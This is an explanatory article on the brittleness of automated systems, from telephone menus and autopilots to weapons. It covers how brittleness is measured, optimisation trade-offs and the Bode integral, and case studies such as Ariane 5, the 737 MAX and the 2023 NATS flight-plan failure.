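# Brittleness of Automated Systems: Why Automation Fails Abruptly Outside Expected Conditions

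## What brittleness means

Brittleness in an automated system is a sudden, steep fall in performance when conditions pass the limits the system can handle. The word comes from the study of materials, where a brittle solid carries its load with little visible strain and then snaps. Engineers generally call telephone menus, autopilots, driverless cars and weapons brittle when they perform well, often very well, in the conditions their designers expected but fail abruptly outside them.

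In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the defence analyst Paul Scharre used automated telephone helplines to explain what might go wrong with weapons that select and attack targets on their own. He wrote that anyone who has been frustrated by such a helpline, or has set an alarm clock to p.m. instead of a.m., has already experienced the problem. These machines do exactly what their programmers or users told them to do, which makes them dependable when the instructions fit the situation but maddening when they don't. A human clerk can notice that a caller's problem is not on the list and try something else, but an automated menu can do this only if someone has programmed it to.

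The clock is the simpler case. Its owner wants to wake at seven in the morning but sets the alarm for seven in the evening. The clock works correctly and rings twelve hours late. This is still a failure by Scharre's definition, which covers any case in which a system stops behaving as its operator intended. Woods (2022), an engineer, makes the same point about designers in slides on the website of the FAA, the US aviation regulator: the system does what it was designed to do, but that turns out not to be what the designer wanted.

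Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, traces the worry about brittleness to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about "literal-minded machines" and applies it to today's AI agents. According to Dekker and Woods in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), a literal-minded system cannot detect whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. It takes the action that would be right in the modelled world, and the mismatch causes the harm.

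### The envelope and its boundary

An automated system's operating envelope is the range of conditions in which it performs as intended, whether or not anyone has identified that range correctly. A telephone menu's envelope might include callers who speak clearly and want one of six services. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), David Woods defines brittleness as "a rapid fall off or collapse of performance" when events push a system beyond its boundaries. Woods helped found resilience engineering, the study of how systems keep working in unexpected conditions.

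He uses "boundary" to mean a transition zone where a system shifts from one regime of performance to another. The zone can be crisp or blurred, fixed or moving, well understood or badly misjudged. Brittleness is therefore separate from the size of the envelope. A system with a narrow envelope may lose performance slowly as it leaves that envelope, while one with an enormous envelope may fail completely at once. Widening the envelope makes such failures rarer but doesn't by itself make them less abrupt.

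### Neighbouring faults

Brittleness is different from low reliability, though the two are easily confused. Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required for a stated time under stated conditions, while brittleness concerns what happens outside those conditions. In *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), an interview in the software-engineering magazine Increment, Woods called reliability a record of the past that predicts the future only if the future resembles the past. A helpline may resolve 95 of every 100 calls for years and still be brittle if the remaining callers are sent round the menu until they hang up. An old car that starts four mornings in five, whatever the weather, is unreliable but hardly brittle.

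Brittleness also doesn't require a broken part or a programming error. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. NASA reduced the errors in the space shuttle's half-million lines of code to zero. But even a program without errors follows a specification that covers only the situations its writers thought of.

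It is not always clear whether a failure comes from a bug or an unanticipated situation. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the flight nearly ended in disaster. Scharre classifies this as an unanticipated interaction with the environment, because everyone knew about the date line but no test had revealed what the software would do there. It could also be called a coding mistake.

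Brittleness is more closely related to robustness, the ability to keep performing under kinds of disturbance that somebody foresaw. Engineers can build in robustness by listing the threats and strengthening the system against each. A system lacks robustness if it fails under a listed threat, but even a system that withstands them all may be brittle and collapse under the first threat that isn't on the list.

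Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, goes further and argues that the two properties trade off against each other. He draws on a 2000 paper by Jean Carlson and John Doyle, who found that systems tuned to cope with expected disturbances were fragile to unexpected ones. Woods says that as such systems grow larger and more interconnected, their average performance rises and so does the proportion of large collapses. That would explain why breakdowns keep surprising organisations whose indicators are improving. He supports the claim with examples of outages but gives no count of collapses over time, so it is better read as a well-argued pattern than as a measured law.

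Deliberate attack is a different problem from brittleness, although the two can overlap. In 2015 two hackers showed that they could exploit security holes to take over the transmission, steering and brakes of certain cars on the road. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI, lists brittleness and adversarial vulnerability separately among the risks that buyers should treat as design problems and not blame on operators. But an enemy can also exploit brittleness by looking for the limits of what a system can handle. Scharre describes opponents who learn a system's predictable behavior and use it to trick the system. A brittle system can also fail without an attacker, as the alarm clock does.

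### Degrading, stretching and collapsing

Graceful degradation is a gradual loss of performance as conditions worsen. A phone degrades gracefully when it dims its screen and stops background downloads on a low battery, which it can do because its designers knew that batteries run low. In the Increment interview, Woods treats such a reduced mode as one form of robustness because it is a response prepared for a threat that people already understand.

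Woods uses another term, graceful extensibility, for threats that nobody has understood. It means the ability to stretch and adapt when a surprise challenges the system's limits. An extensible system finds new resources or new ways of working and continues past its old limits, whereas a degrading system gives up some performance in an orderly way. Woods calls graceful extensibility the opposite of brittleness, and has also redefined brittleness as too little extensibility to manage the risk of saturation, which occurs when present demands use up all of a system's capacity to respond.

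His standard example is a hospital emergency room after an accident with mass casualties. The room can handle only so many patients by itself. To keep going, it needs staff from other departments, more floor space and quicker access to the diagnostic units, and the departments that provide these have to notice the need before the room runs out of capacity. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, existing guidelines told doctors to respond aggressively to low blood oxygen. Physicians compared what they were seeing through an informal network and learned that this could be an over-response. An example of brittleness from the same months is the revised guidance that the Centers for Disease Control, the US public-health agency, sent hospitals several times a day. Hospital systems struggled to keep up.

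In these cases, people do the stretching. Woods, in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, says that in automation generally, some people in some roles provide, ad hoc, the extensibility that the designed system lacks. A telephone menu with no clerk behind it has no extensibility, so in Woods's terms it is maximally brittle, however well it handles the six things on its list.

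### Why owners misplace the boundary

Woods argues that every system has a boundary because resources are finite and the world changes. With finite resources, designers can prepare for only some of the things that might happen, so every plan and program contains a partial model of its surroundings. As the world changes, events keep occurring that the model leaves out. Woods calls these events model surprises and distinguishes them from events that are merely rare. He treats Houston's flood during Hurricane Harvey, the third "one-in-500-year" flood there in three years, as a familiar kind of event whose frequency people had badly underestimated. Better frequency estimates would not help with a model surprise, because the model leaves out that kind of event entirely.

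The boundary of the envelope also moves, because it depends on both what the system can do and the demands placed on it. A change in the surroundings therefore shifts the boundary even if nobody changes the system. Improving the system can also bring the boundary closer. According to Woods, managers use the gain to do more, faster and in more complicated ways, which uses up the slack.

Managers usually think the system can handle a wider range of conditions than it can. Woods attributes this largely to staff, who anticipate bottlenecks and improvise around gaps in the design so well that managers see only a smooth record and credit the machinery. Under pressure to produce more, managers may then cut the slack that made this improvising possible. When a surprise does cause trouble, the organisation tends to conclude that somebody departed from the plan, and it tightens the rules, which leaves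 staff less room to improvise next time.

The claim that a finite system cannot handle everything is nearly a truism, and accepting it doesn't reveal where any particular system will fail. The claim that owners misjudge where their systems' limits lie is more informative. It rests on case studies of hospitals, spaceflight and internet services, which show clearly how this misjudgment happens but not how often owners judge the limits correctly.

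A more serious objection is that better technology will push the boundary out so far that it stops mattering. Woods reports hearing versions of this objection since 1987, when hopes for AI rested largely on expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists). In his lecture abstract, he answers it by citing the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and the collapse of the Texas energy supply in 2021. Both were failures of large organisations and infrastructure, so they are good evidence that boundaries persist but don't show much about what a more capable algorithm could do.

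Scharre concedes that more sophisticated systems take account of more variables and work in more situations, and he allows in a footnote that a future general AI might in theory adapt to novel ones. But he argues that sophistication also makes a system harder to predict, even for trained operators. Everybody understands a toaster's tiny envelope, but a car that can cross a crowded city has a far bigger one, and nobody can say exactly where it ends.

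### Reliable and liable to run amok

Scharre contrasts two intuitions behind public arguments about automation. One is that machines are more dependable than people. Autopilots have made flying safer, and human drivers were killing more than 30,000 people a year in the United States when he wrote. The other is that machines slip out of control and do something terrible. Both science fiction and ordinary experience with computers reinforce that fear.

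Scharre thinks both have a basis in reality, and that one system will often bear out both. Because the system executes its instructions exactly, it performs steadily inside the envelope and persists senselessly outside it. He also rejects the common description of complex autonomous systems as simply "unpredictable". Such a system may be predictable and safe under most operating conditions, but nobody can confidently verify its behaviour under all of them.

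Some invented numbers show how the two intuitions fit together. Suppose a machine makes an error in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary situations and in half of all unusual ones, while a person errs in 1 of 100 ordinary situations and 1 of 10 unusual ones. If a fraction *p* of situations is unusual, the overall error rates are

machine: 0.001(1 − *p*) + 0.5*p*

person: 0.01(1 − *p*) + 0.1*p*

The machine and the person make errors at the same overall rate when *p* is about 0.022. If fewer than about 22 situations in 1,000 are unusual, the machine makes fewer errors overall, even though it errs five times as often as the person in the unusual ones. If 5 percent of situations are unusual, the person makes fewer errors. Two people who disagree about which is better may both be right about the machine but have different values of *p* in mind. They may also weigh the errors differently, since a count of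 errors leaves out how much harm each one can do before somebody stops it.

The person's 1 in 10 is as much a guess as the machine's one half, and it is the figure people most often leave out. People fail outside their experience too, though Scharre plausibly writes that autonomous systems may make mistakes in unexpected situations that humans would not have made. His report includes an example of human failure. On 1 June 2009 the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 froze over the Atlantic and the autopilot disengaged. The aircraft was still flying normally. Within eleven seconds the pilots correctly recognised that they had lost their airspeed readings, but they then made a series of errors that stalled the aircraft and killed all 228 people on board.

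Scharre attributes their confusion partly to opaque automation and poor displays, so the crash can't be blamed solely on the people or the machine. It does show that we can't assume people will perform reliably in unusual conditions. Finding out whether a person would have coped where a machine failed requires testing both on the same unusual cases and counting the failures of each.

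## Measuring how brittle a system is

A curve that plots performance against steadily worsening conditions separates conditions just past a system's limits from those far beyond them, whereas a count of errors on ordinary and unusual cases groups them together. In *Brittle System Analysis* (1999), Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, researchers at General Electric, used such a curve to quantify brittleness.

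For a helpline that recognises speech, for example, background noise is a stress. The designers specify a tolerance, *T*, the range of noise in which the helpline should work. On a graph of performance against noise, the area under the curve inside *T* is the hardness, *H*, and the area under the curve beyond *T* is the ductility, *D*. Bush and colleagues define brittleness as *H*/*D*, which is high when nearly all of a system's useful performance lies inside its tolerance. They measure stress only from the edge of *T* outwards, but the scale here starts at zero so that both areas share one axis.

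They also wrote an equation for how useful a system is to the person using it:

utility = P(*x* in *T*) × *H* × *U*(normal) + P(*x* outside *T*) × *D* × *U*(robust)

Here *P* is the probability that conditions *x* fall inside or outside the tolerance, and each *U* is the value the user puts on performance in that case. According to Bush and colleagues, designers choose settings by looking at the first term, which covers normal operation, and rarely examine the second.

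The equation is more useful as a reminder than as a formula for calculation. Because *H* is an area, it grows with the width of the tolerance as well as the height of the curve. A wider tolerance also makes conditions more likely to fall inside it, so the equation counts the benefit of the extra width twice. Using average performance inside and outside the tolerance, instead of areas, gives a fairer comparison.

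### Two systems compared

Suppose two hypothetical systems both tolerate stress up to 10, and a performance of 1 is perfect. System A performs excellently up to that limit, and System B performs slightly worse. Beyond that, A collapses while B declines slowly, both in a straight line.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Performance up to stress 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Stress at which performance reaches zero | 10.5 | 20 |
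| Hardness, *H* | 9.9 | 9 |
| Ductility, *D* | 0.2475 | 4.5 |
| Brittleness, *H*/*D* | 40 | 2 |
| Average performance from 10 to 15 | 0.0495 | 0.675 |

Now let a fraction *q* of all use fall outside the tolerance, spread evenly between 10 and 15. The overall averages are

A: 0.99(1 − *q*) + 0.0495*q*

B: 0.90(1 − *q*) + 0.675*q*

A has the better average until *q* reaches about 12.6 percent. If performance outside the tolerance matters 100 times as much to the user, perhaps because failures there injure people, the threshold drops to about 0.14 percent, or one case in 700.

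A buyer who goes by the average score will therefore pick the more brittle system unless at least about one case in eight comes from outside the tolerance. A test set drawn from ordinary operation may contain no such cases. A would then outscore the other system 0.99 to 0.90, whether it collapsed at 10.5 or at 30.

Average scores favor the more brittle system here because it also performs better within the tolerance. The definition of brittleness doesn't require this. Bush and colleagues assume in their simulation that a more brittle component gains more within tolerance and loses more outside it, so the simulation can't be evidence that this trade-off exists.

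*A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design* (2025) ranks four alternative engineering designs by performance and by probability of failure, and the better a design performed, the more likely it was to fail. Among three of them, the best performer had a failure probability of 8.8 percent and the worst had 1.6 percent. However, the designs came from an optimisation, which makes this pattern much more likely.

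### Where the materials analogy holds

The terms "hardness" and "ductility" come from the study of metals. Bush and colleagues note that adding impurities to a pure metal makes it stronger but more brittle, and they expect the same from adding efficient but sensitive components to a system. The analogy also distinguishes temporary from permanent damage. A phone call that crackles in a tunnel and then clears is like elastic strain in a metal, which disappears when the load is removed, while a call that drops and stays dropped is like plastic strain, which remains.

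The analogy is looser for brittleness itself. Klishin, Kirkley and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robust design from systems physics* that a material's strength, or how much force it withstands before breaking, is independent of its ductility, or how far it deforms before breaking. A steel rod can be both strong and ductile.

The ratio *H*/*D* combines two such properties into one number, so it can't replace looking at the curve. If engineers extended System A's tolerance from 10 to 20 and left the drop just as steep, its ratio would double to 80, though the only change would be that the system performs well over a wider range. A third system might perform at 0.90 up to 10, fall at once to 0.45 and stay there until 20. Its ratio would be 2, the same as System B's, even though it loses half its performance at the boundary.

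### How optimising produces a cliff

Designers rarely intend a steep drop, but they can create one by improving a system against the disturbances they expect. Woods's claim that robustness to expected disturbances makes a system fragile to others rests on Carlson and Doyle's work. Their *Highly Optimized Tolerance* demonstrated the effect with a simple model of a forest.

The forest is a grid of 32 by 32 sites, each either bare or holding a tree. A spark lands on one site, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. The yield is the density of trees minus the average loss to fire. With random planting, the yield rises with density until most of the trees join into one cluster. Above that density, a single spark can destroy most of the forest, and the yield falls towards zero.

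A planner who knows where sparks tend to land can do much better by leaving lines of bare sites as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle's procedure plants one tree at a time, always where it adds most to the expected yield. It reached yields above 0.9 at densities where a random forest would mostly burn.

Firebreaks take up land that could hold trees, so the best plan has many of them where sparks are common and few where sparks are rare. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out the balance exactly for a continuous version of the forest. In two dimensions, the best area *s* for a patch where sparks have probability *p* is

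*s* = (*k*/*p*)^(2/3)

where *k* depends on the cost of firebreaks. Where sparks are eight times rarer, the patches should be four times larger.

This layout makes sense while the sparks keep to their pattern. If they land evenly across the forest instead, they will often hit the large, unprotected patches, and big fires become more frequent than small ones. A single tree left standing in a firebreak also lets the fire through. The randomly planted forest has neither weakness, although its fires are bigger on average.

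Carlson and Doyle call this condition highly optimized tolerance. It depends on an expected pattern of hazards, a limit on the resources for protection, and a designer who maximises yield within that limit. The neglected regions appear only when the hazards are uneven, since evenly spread sparks call for equal patches. Carlson and Doyle suggest that power grids and computer networks are in a similar condition. The internet, for example, tolerates the loss of a router but is very sensitive to bugs in network software.

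These are analogies, and Carlson and Doyle say their model isn't meant to represent any real system realistically. It also doesn't fit real forests well. In the version that Newman and colleagues solved, the share of fires above a given size falls off with an exponent of 3/2, while the measured exponent for real forest fires is about 1/2.

Newman and colleagues object that much of the brittleness comes from maximising the average yield. They made the planner in the forest model averse to large losses and ran the model again on a 128 by 128 grid. The average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with a strong aversion and to 0.888 with a stronger one, but disastrous fires became far rarer and losing the whole forest became impossible.

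They conjectured that the cautiously designed forest would also cope better with misplaced trees and changes in where sparks land, because its largest patches are smaller. They also warned that caution could reduce performance more in other models. Still, their result means that an optimised system need not fail abruptly. Much depends on whether the designer made avoiding disaster part of the goal.

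### The price of suppressing disturbances

Feedback control has a mathematical theorem about a related trade-off. A feedback controller, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, measures the gap between what a machine is doing and what it should be doing, and corrects it. Disturbances arrive at different frequencies, from slow drift to rapid shaking. The sensitivity |*S*| is the factor by which the control loop multiplies a disturbance at a given frequency, ω. Below 1 it suppresses the disturbance, and above 1 it makes it worse. The engineer Hendrik Bode found a rule for machines that are stable even without a controller, and later researchers extended it to unstable ones. In the extended form, over all frequencies,

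∫ ln |*S*(*j*ω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles)

The unstable poles describe how fast the machine would diverge if nobody controlled it. A stable machine has none, so the total is zero. Stein (2003), in the printed version of a 1989 lecture, treats this as a conservation law and compares the control engineer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not get rid of it.

If a stable machine's controller cuts disturbances tenfold over a band of frequencies one unit wide, it must amplify disturbances at other frequencies. The natural logarithm of the amplification factor, integrated over those frequencies, must equal ln 10, or about 2.3. If the controller spreads the amplification evenly, the factor is about 1.8 over a band four units wide and ten over a band one unit wide.

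The theorem applies to a linear control loop that has one input and one output, stays constant over time, and is stable once the controller is running. The loop's response must also die away quickly enough at high frequencies. Frazzoli's MIT lecture notes, *Bode Integral* (2011), give a lower total for loops whose response dies away more slowly, so suppression can outweigh amplification in those loops.

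Stein argues that real hardware behaves predictably only up to some frequency, which he calls the available bandwidth, so all the amplification has to occur below it. The designer therefore can't spread the amplification so thinly over an infinite range of frequencies that nobody would notice it, although the conditions alone seem to allow this.

His main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that was too unstable for a pilot to fly for long without automatic help. If *p* is the unstable pole, *b* is the frequency up to which the designers want good control and *a* is the available bandwidth, the smallest possible peak in sensitivity is

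exp[(π*p* + *b*)/*a*]

Stein put these at 6, 3 and 40 radians per second, so even the best possible controller would amplify disturbances at some frequencies by a factor of about 1.75. That was too much to meet the usual military safety margins. Several design teams had argued for years about why none could meet the margins, and the aircraft flew only because it was allowed to fall short of the specification.

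Bode's integral doesn't by itself imply a sudden collapse, because doubling the disturbance to a linear system only doubles the response. The sudden collapse happens when the controls reach a physical limit. In Stein's simulation of the X-29, small commands from the pilot produced large but proportionate responses. With larger commands, the control surfaces could no longer move fast enough, and a slight further increase sent the aircraft out of control. Press reports blamed a similar limit for the 1989 crash of a prototype Gripen fighter, although the official inquiry had not finished when Stein gave his lecture.

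### Whether a design can improve on both

System B gives up some performance inside the tolerance to get more outside it. An engineer could instead ask for a System C that performs at 0.99 up to 10 and then declines as slowly as B. Klishin and colleagues allow for this by plotting designs by strength and ductility, where one design can beat another on both. They study how well the layout of something like a ship survives a change in its requirements, but the same kind of plot applies to other systems.

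Control engineering has examples of gains like this. In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer (2025) re-examined detailed NASA models of the X-29. In one model, engineers had added a filter that made the controller respond earlier to the aircraft's motion. The filter lowered the peak sensitivity and widened the effective bandwidth from about 16 to about 40 radians per second. Bode's integral was exactly the same with and without the filter, because the filter had shifted sensitivity to frequencies where it did less harm.

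Stein said that available bandwidth depends only on the hardware, but Grauer shows that the control design matters too. Grauer also tried the method on a newer supersonic aircraft, the X-59, and concluded that Stein's quick calculation is useful for insight but too imprecise to set design limits.

Living things avoid some trade-offs by combining different kinds of parts. *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) describes nervous systems that pair a fast, inaccurate layer with a slow, accurate one, so the whole is both fast and accurate although no single component is.

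By contrast, *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) offers analytical and numerical evidence that networks with linear dynamics can't have both the best possible robustness and the best possible performance. This is compatible with the examples in which both improved, because a mediocre design may have room to improve both, and a new component or architecture may move the limit. But a designer who has already used up the easy gains should expect the next increase in average performance to make the system perform worse outside the tolerance. A buyer can't use the trade-off theorems to determine whether a particular system has reached that point.

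### What one curve leaves out

For all these measures, someone has to choose which kind of stress to plot on the horizontal axis. A real helpline has to handle noise, strong accents, angry callers and unexpected requests, and each has its own curve. People who design metrics for AI agents face the same choice.

Testing each stress separately isn't enough, because stresses combine. Flight engineers traditionally check how large an error an aircraft can tolerate in the strength of a control response and, separately, in its timing. Grauer notes that an aircraft can pass both checks and still be close to instability when small errors of both kinds occur together. Engineers can guard against this by calculating the smallest error, of either kind or both combined, that would make the aircraft unstable. They can do this because one mathematical description covers both kinds of error. No comparable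 description covers noise, accents and unplanned requests.

The parts of a system may also have a different curve from the whole, and the best place for a brittle part depends on how much harm a late failure does. Bush and colleagues simulated components in a chain and got the best performance with the most brittle component last, where it could do least damage to the others. They recommend nearly the opposite for data networks, where it is better to lose a message early than after the network has carried it most of the way.

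*D* is also hard to measure. It covers conditions that seldom occur and that testers may have good reason not to create, and establishing that a failure is rare takes many trials. For very brittle systems, *D* is tiny, so small errors in it have large effects on the ratio. If System A reached zero at 11 instead of 10.5, its brittleness would fall from 40 to 20, although most users would notice little difference.

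Woods prefers to track how much capacity a system has left and compare it with current and coming demands. Operators can do this before anything fails, but they have to forecast the demands, and a forecast is likely to miss surprises.

Testers can also mistake stability for good behaviour outside the design range. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) define stability by how much a system's output changes after a small change in its input. They use "robustness" for something closer to graceful degradation, namely whether performance declines gently near the edge of the design range or slightly outside it.

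A system can have either property without the other. Larwood and colleagues describe an indicator that shows green when a reading is above 50 percent and red otherwise. It may flicker between the colours when the reading hovers around 50, in the middle of its intended range. Their example of the opposite weakness is a program that learns by filling in a table of situations and responses. It may respond consistently to every situation in the table, but it has no response for one that never came up in training.

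The two problems also need different fixes. Engineers can stop the light from flickering by making it turn green at 52 percent and red at 48. For conditions outside the design range, Larwood and colleagues suggest warning the operator when the system reaches the edge of its design range, or designing for a somewhat wider range than anyone expects to need. They acknowledge that a system may have trouble detecting that edge, and that how to check whether designers have defined the range correctly is still an open research question.

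## When fixed rules meet cases nobody listed

Designers can misjudge the range of cases a system handles without noticing, because they never write down some of its limits. Suppose a payroll program calculates the length of a shift by subtracting the start time from the finish time. This works for all the office staff its designer had in mind. Then the company hires a night guard who works from 22:00 to 06:00. The program subtracts 22 from 6 and gets minus 16 hours instead of 8.

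Unless the designer added a check for negative hours, the program docks the guard 16 hours' pay. A check that rejects negative hours may halt the whole pay run, so nobody gets paid. The arithmetic is correct either way, but the rule relied on the unstated assumption that every shift ends on the day it began, which was false for the guard's shift.

The designer can repair the rule by adding 24 to any negative answer. That gives the guard eight hours, which is right on every night of the year except the two when the clocks change, because those days don't have 24 hours. The guard works nine hours on the night the clocks go back and seven on the night they go forward.

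Fixed rules usually fail on cases their designer did not foresee. Each rule relies on facts that hold in all the foreseen cases, so nobody has a reason to mention them. Eventually an input arrives for which one of those facts is false. The program applies the rule anyway and either takes a wrong action or shuts down.

### Why listing every case fails

A program with many conditions has too many possible cases to list and test them all. One whose behaviour depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions has 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. A computer running one test a second would finish in about 12 days, but somebody also has to decide the right answer for each case. At a minute per case, that would take one person more than eight years of 40-hour weeks. Every extra condition doubles the count, so 30 conditions give over a billion. Real inputs such as speeds and times also have far more than two possible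 values.

Testers can save a lot of work if they assume that few conditions interact. Eight well-chosen tests are enough to try every pair of settings among 20 conditions. But this only helps with conditions somebody has listed. The payroll designer could test every combination of overtime, holidays and pay grades and still not know how the system handles midnight.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had worked well on the Ariane 4 and that the new rocket didn't need.

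The software ran in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One part of the software aligns the unit before launch and serves no purpose after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers had let this part keep running for a while so that, if a countdown stopped in its last seconds, they could restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software, and it was still running about 40 seconds into the flight.

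During that time the software converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value went over the limit. The processor registered an error and shut down.

The engineers had found seven variables that could cause an error of this kind and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent, and they reasoned that these had either physical limits or a large margin of safety. For the velocity value, this was true on Ariane 4. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables.

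The error destroyed the rocket only because the specification also required the unit to shut down its processor after any error of this type, on the assumption that errors come from random hardware faults, which a backup can cover. The backup ran identical software and had stopped about 0.05 seconds earlier for the same reason. The active unit then transmitted diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the computer swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

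The huge number of possible cases doesn't excuse the missing Ariane 5 test, because the case nobody tested was the rocket's own planned path. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals for the predicted flight would have exposed the fault. The project had originally planned to include the real units in its simulations of the complete flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified.

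### The F-22 and the 737 MAX

The 2007 F-22 failure at the international date line, which Scharre describes, is much less well documented. Accounts differ on details such as how many aircraft were involved and which systems they lost.

At the International Date Line, the date changes by a day and longitude switches from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east. A program that subtracts one longitude from another will calculate that an aircraft flying from 179.9 degrees west to 179.9 degrees east has travelled 359.8 degrees, when it has moved 0.2. The F-22's software may have relied on the date or longitude changing smoothly, but that is a guess.

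The assumption behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes was that a sensor's readings would be correct. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose back down. This was a sensible response to a high angle of attack, but MCAS acted on the sensor's reading even when it was wrong.

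On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down when it should have done nothing. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board, as DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported. A similar malfunction in Ethiopia five months later killed 157, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. Indonesia's official inquiry named nine contributing factors. One of them, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), was that Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on a single angle-of-attack sensor. The software therefore had no second reading to check the false one against.

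In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor first among the safety issues. It also listed a reset that let the system repeat its command, so one faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

Sensor faults are foreseeable, and Boeing's safety assessment did consider how pilots would deal with faults in the flight controls. The protection against such faults depended on assumptions, based on FAA guidance, about how pilots would recognise a fault and respond. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that events in the accidents did not match those assumptions.

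### Two places called DVL

On 28 August 2023, one flight plan stopped automatic flight-plan processing at NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the UK. The plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, complied with international standards. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how the plan caused the failure.

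A flight plan lists waypoints, which are named positions along a route. Before the plan reached NATS, the European agency Eurocontrol had added more waypoints, as it normally does. NATS's software then had to find the part of the route that crossed UK airspace. It found the entry point and began looking for an exit point that also appeared in the original plan. It rejected two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them. The next was DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. The original plan included a DVL, so the software accepted Deauville as the exit point. But the DVL in the original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain.

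The software had now worked out a route that left UK airspace before entering it. It correctly rejected this as invalid, raised a critical error and disconnected itself so that no corrupt data would reach air traffic controllers. The backup took over and received the same plan. It had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so it made the same match and disconnected too. Both systems had stopped within about 20 seconds. According to NATS and its supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, the backup was mainly meant to cover hardware faults and failed connections, and neither had occurred.

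Restarting the software didn't help, because the system that delivered flight plans kept each one at the front of its queue until the software confirmed that it had finished processing it, and the software could never finish this one. Every time engineers restored the connection, the same plan arrived and stopped the software again. NATS contacted the supplier after more than four hours, and the supplier's engineers found a solution within about half an hour. In the meantime, staff entered plans by hand at about 60 an hour, compared with the usual 800 an hour on a busy day. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

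NATS describes the failure as the result of an extremely rare coincidence of six features in one flight plan, including a repeated waypoint name on both sides of UK airspace and an exit point missing from the original plan. If any one of the six had been absent, the software would have processed the plan normally. It had handled over 15 million plans since 2018, none with this combination, and NATS says testing every combination was not feasible.

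The coincidence is less surprising than it sounds. If six independent features each appear in one of every 15 plans, all six will appear together about once in 11 million plans. The real features are probably not independent, and nobody has published their frequencies, but the calculation shows how ordinary features can combine into a very rare case. The software processed roughly three million plans a year, so a one-in-15-million case should turn up about every five years.

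More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another, which is well known in the industry. NATS had written a guide for the supplier that covered duplicate waypoints, but the supplier missed this part of the logic while writing the software, so the program assumed that each waypoint code referred to only one place.

NATS also told the review that the software couldn't have set the plan aside for a person to handle, because the error stopped it from completing its checks. Later tests by NATS weakened that argument by showing that the original 2018 version would have set the plan aside and carried on with other flights, because it had a separate check for nonsensical results. The supplier left that check out of its 2021 rewrite, and NATS had not known the check existed.

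### What inspection and proof can do

An advantage of fixed rules is that people can read them, so after a failure engineers can often find the exact step that went wrong and correct it. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recovered both inertial units and reproduced the failure in simulation. NATS identified the missing logic and installed a permanent fix within 21 days. However, a fix for one case doesn't cover the next. The Civil Aviation Authority said it would press NATS to make sure the system could keep running after errors that nobody had specified.

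Engineers can sometimes go further and prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. A proof covers every input the specification allows, so it avoids the problem of a million separate tests. It generally has the form

if assumptions *A* hold, then the program has property *S*

A proof of this kind leaves two questions open. The first is whether *A* is true where the program will run. Suppose engineers had proved that the velocity conversion in Ariane's software could never fail as long as the value stayed within the range expected on Ariane 4. The proof would still have been valid when Ariane 5 exploded, but it would not have applied to that flight, because *A*, the assumption that the value stayed within that range, was false.

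Proving that a system meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is what anyone wants. Ariane's specification required the inertial reference unit to shut down after an error, and the Board noted that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it". A proof of compliance would have confirmed only that the unit would shut down as specified. Similarly, a proof that MCAS pushed the nose down whenever its sensor reported a high angle of attack would not have protected the passengers if the sensor was wrong.

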